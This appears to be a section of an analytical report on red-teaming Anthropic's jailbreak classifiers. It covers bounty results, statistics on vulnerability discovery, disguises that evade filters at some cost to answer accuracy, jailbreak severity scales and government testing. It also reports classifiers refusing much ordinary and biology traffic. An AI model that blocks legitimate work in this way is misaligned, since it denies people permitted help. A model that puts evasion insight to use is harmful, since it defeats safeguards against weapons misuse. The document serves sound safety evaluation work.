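The FAR.AI leaderboard scores models only on harmful requests, so it doesn't make this adjustment. When Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July, Anthropic was still blocking almost all biology questions to that model. Its perfect result in biology therefore came with heavy restrictions on legitimate biologists. The leaderboard can't show how much of Fable 5's lead over Grok and Gemini came from better classifiers and how much from blocking more.

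### The 2025 bounty and public demonstration

Sharma and colleagues report that in Anthropic's first large human test of Constitutional Classifiers, 183 active participants spent over 3,000 hours in two months attacking a prototype for a reward of up to $15,000. They had to find one jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions, and none of them did. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result is weak evidence of how hard it would be to evade a filter that a company could put into service.

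In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration in which participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past a filter. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

These two results are consistent. The demonstration's 339 participants found one clearly universal jailbreak in what Anthropic estimates was 3,700 hours of work. At that rate, participants in a 3,000-hour bounty would find none about 44% of the time.

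Anthropic's figure of 3,700 hours counts only the 339 participants who got past at least one question. Counting everyone who tried raises the total to 13,960 people, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours, which makes the same discovery look almost three times as hard.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live service it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering them and blocked new methods.

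### Four systems in the red-team programme

Cunningham and colleagues later used paid red-teamers to compare the four classifier systems described earlier. The red-teamers looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

For each question, a language model used answers from a model without safeguards to write a rubric listing the points a detailed answer should contain. Separate language model calls then checked how many of these points a red-teamer's answer included. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as much as the unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that produces harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

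Because discoveries were so rare, chance could have had a large effect on the results. If a system's true rate is λ discoveries per thousand attempts, and red-teamers make n thousand attempts, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k discoveries:

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

This formula gives the true rates compatible with each count. The last column of the table shows the 95% interval.

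| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Production system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The production system has the lowest rate, but all four intervals overlap. If the older design and the production system were equally hard to break, we would expect about three of their 14 vulnerabilities to be in the production system, and it would have one or none about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older design's rate. If all four systems were equally strong, a result at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5%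 of the time. The evidence that the newer designs are better as a group is therefore stronger than the evidence for any ranking among them.

More testing could settle the question, but Anthropic would need roughly 2.4 million attempts on each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate half that of the older design.

Even these calculations are optimistic, because they assume discoveries are independent. Red-teamers made the 198,000 attempts on the production system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on earlier ones. One skilled person may also have found several of the older design's vulnerabilities.

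The test changed between systems. For the cascade and the production system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the replaced questions, with their rubrics, for practice. It also raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that answered only some questions. Practice should make participants more effective, but lower rewards for partial success might discourage them from reporting an attack that answers six questions. It is unclear which effect was larger.

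False positive rates also differed. On live traffic, the exchange classifier refused about half as much as the older design but still had a lower discovery rate. The production system refused more than the cascade, so stricter blocking could explain part of its apparent advantage.

### How long discoveries took

Red-teamers found four attacks on the older design that got answers to all eight questions. By their own estimates, these took an average of 27 hours each to find. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find. The single high-risk vulnerability found in the production system took 30 hours and didn't yield answers to all eight questions.

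Cunningham and colleagues point out that 30 hours is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break. If discovery times followed an exponential distribution with an average of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 would average about 2.3 hours.

The 30-hour figure also excludes the time spent by people who searched and found nothing. Dividing the total effort of 1,736 hours by the one discovery gives a more cautious measure, but its Poisson interval runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours. No one found an attack that answers all eight questions in those 1,736 hours, which is still compatible with a true rate of one per 580 hours.

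No participant in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty measures what its participants can do for the money on offer, so a well-funded attacker may do better.

### When evasion spoils the answer

An attack can get past a filter and still leave the attacker with a poor answer. Cunningham and colleagues tried two disguises on Claude Opus 4 that had this effect. They tested the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four options each, so guessing would give 25%. One disguise cut accuracy to 32.3%, removing about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing. The other cut it to 49%, removing about half.

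Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long project. If a task needed eight correct answers in a row and errors were independent, the model would complete it 9% of the time at its accuracy without a disguise (74.2%), but only 0.3% of the time at 49% accuracy. An attacker who can check each answer and ask again would lose less.

A less useful answer lowers c_FN, the cost of a miss, so under the cost rule an operator could justify a higher threshold and fewer false positives. But Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found this loss of usefulness disappears as models become more capable. If that holds generally, operators can't rely on evasion to make the most capable models' answers less useful.

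Rubric grading only partly accounts for these losses. A vague answer scores low, but a detailed answer with wrong numbers may still cover most of the rubric's points. Timm and colleagues also used rubrics and say they didn't directly check whether the answers were accurate or would help an attacker.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks treats a harmless trick and a dangerous one alike. In June 2026, after the reported bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic proposed four criteria for telling them apart, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

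- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
- **Breadth:** how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- **Ease of use:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack. Anthropic calls this ease of weaponization.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain it.

Anthropic later published a fuller draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, with five levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The total score on the four criteria determines a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak stays at CJS-0 no matter how broad or easy it is.

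A jailbreak's scores can change over time even if the jailbreak doesn't. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but its capability gain is zero now that ordinary security scanners detect the flaw. Discoverability scores can rise, because a technique that took specialists months to find gets the full score once someone publishes it.

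0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a different scale, from 0 to 10. The shares of companies and models affected make up 40% of the score, flexibility across subjects 30% and the danger of the output 30%. A jailbreak that affects only one of five companies and one of five models can score at most 6.8, however dangerous its output is. Anthropic's scale has no such limit, so a jailbreak of a single, unusually capable model can reach the top level. It could also score highly for capability gain because no other model offers the same help.

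Developers can score only the jailbreaks they hear about. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement and publish it once both sides agree on the timing. The programme doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons.

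### Tests by government institutes

Government institutes can test a developer's safeguards without having a product to sell. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues thank both institutes but don't report their results separately.

Anthropic reported the US centre's favourable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, but didn't say how many attempts the testers made, how long they worked, what they knew about the classifiers, or what the false positive rate was in the tests. Without these details, outsiders can't compare the verdict with the bounty results or with FAR.AI's prices. Anthropic has since promised to let government partners test its most capable models and their safeguards before release.
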